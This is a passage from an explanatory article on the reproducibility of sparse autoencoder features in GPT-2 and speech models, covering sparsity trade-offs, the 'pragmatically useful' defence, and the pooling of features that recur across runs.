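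The features also depend on the autoencoder's design. The number of features determines whether a concept appears whole, split or merged with another, and no size is correct for every purpose. The choice of sparsity method can make features more reproducible but the reconstruction less accurate. In GPT-2, with about the same number of active features, 81 per cent of features were stable with an L1 penalty and the reconstruction explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 52 and 89 per cent for TopK. Even reproducible features could combine several concepts, because training favours merging concepts in every run.

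Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that features don't have to be unique to be useful. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating them as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing the number of features to suit the task. For example, an engineer can use a feature that makes a synthetic voice laugh even if another training run would not have produced it.

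This is a good defence of steering, where researchers can measure success directly. Paulo and Belrose describe a more ambitious hope of listing every feature in a model and using the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. The defence does not cover this use, because a list that changes with the random seed can't support such a guarantee. It also doesn't help a phonetician who wants to know whether HuBERT represents nasality as one concept or several, since the answer could depend on the size of the dictionary.

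Researchers can train several autoencoders and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from the features most likely to recur. After brief further training, the new autoencoder reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary one. For a speech model, researchers would also need to test the recurring features on sounds whose pitch, formants and phonemes are known.
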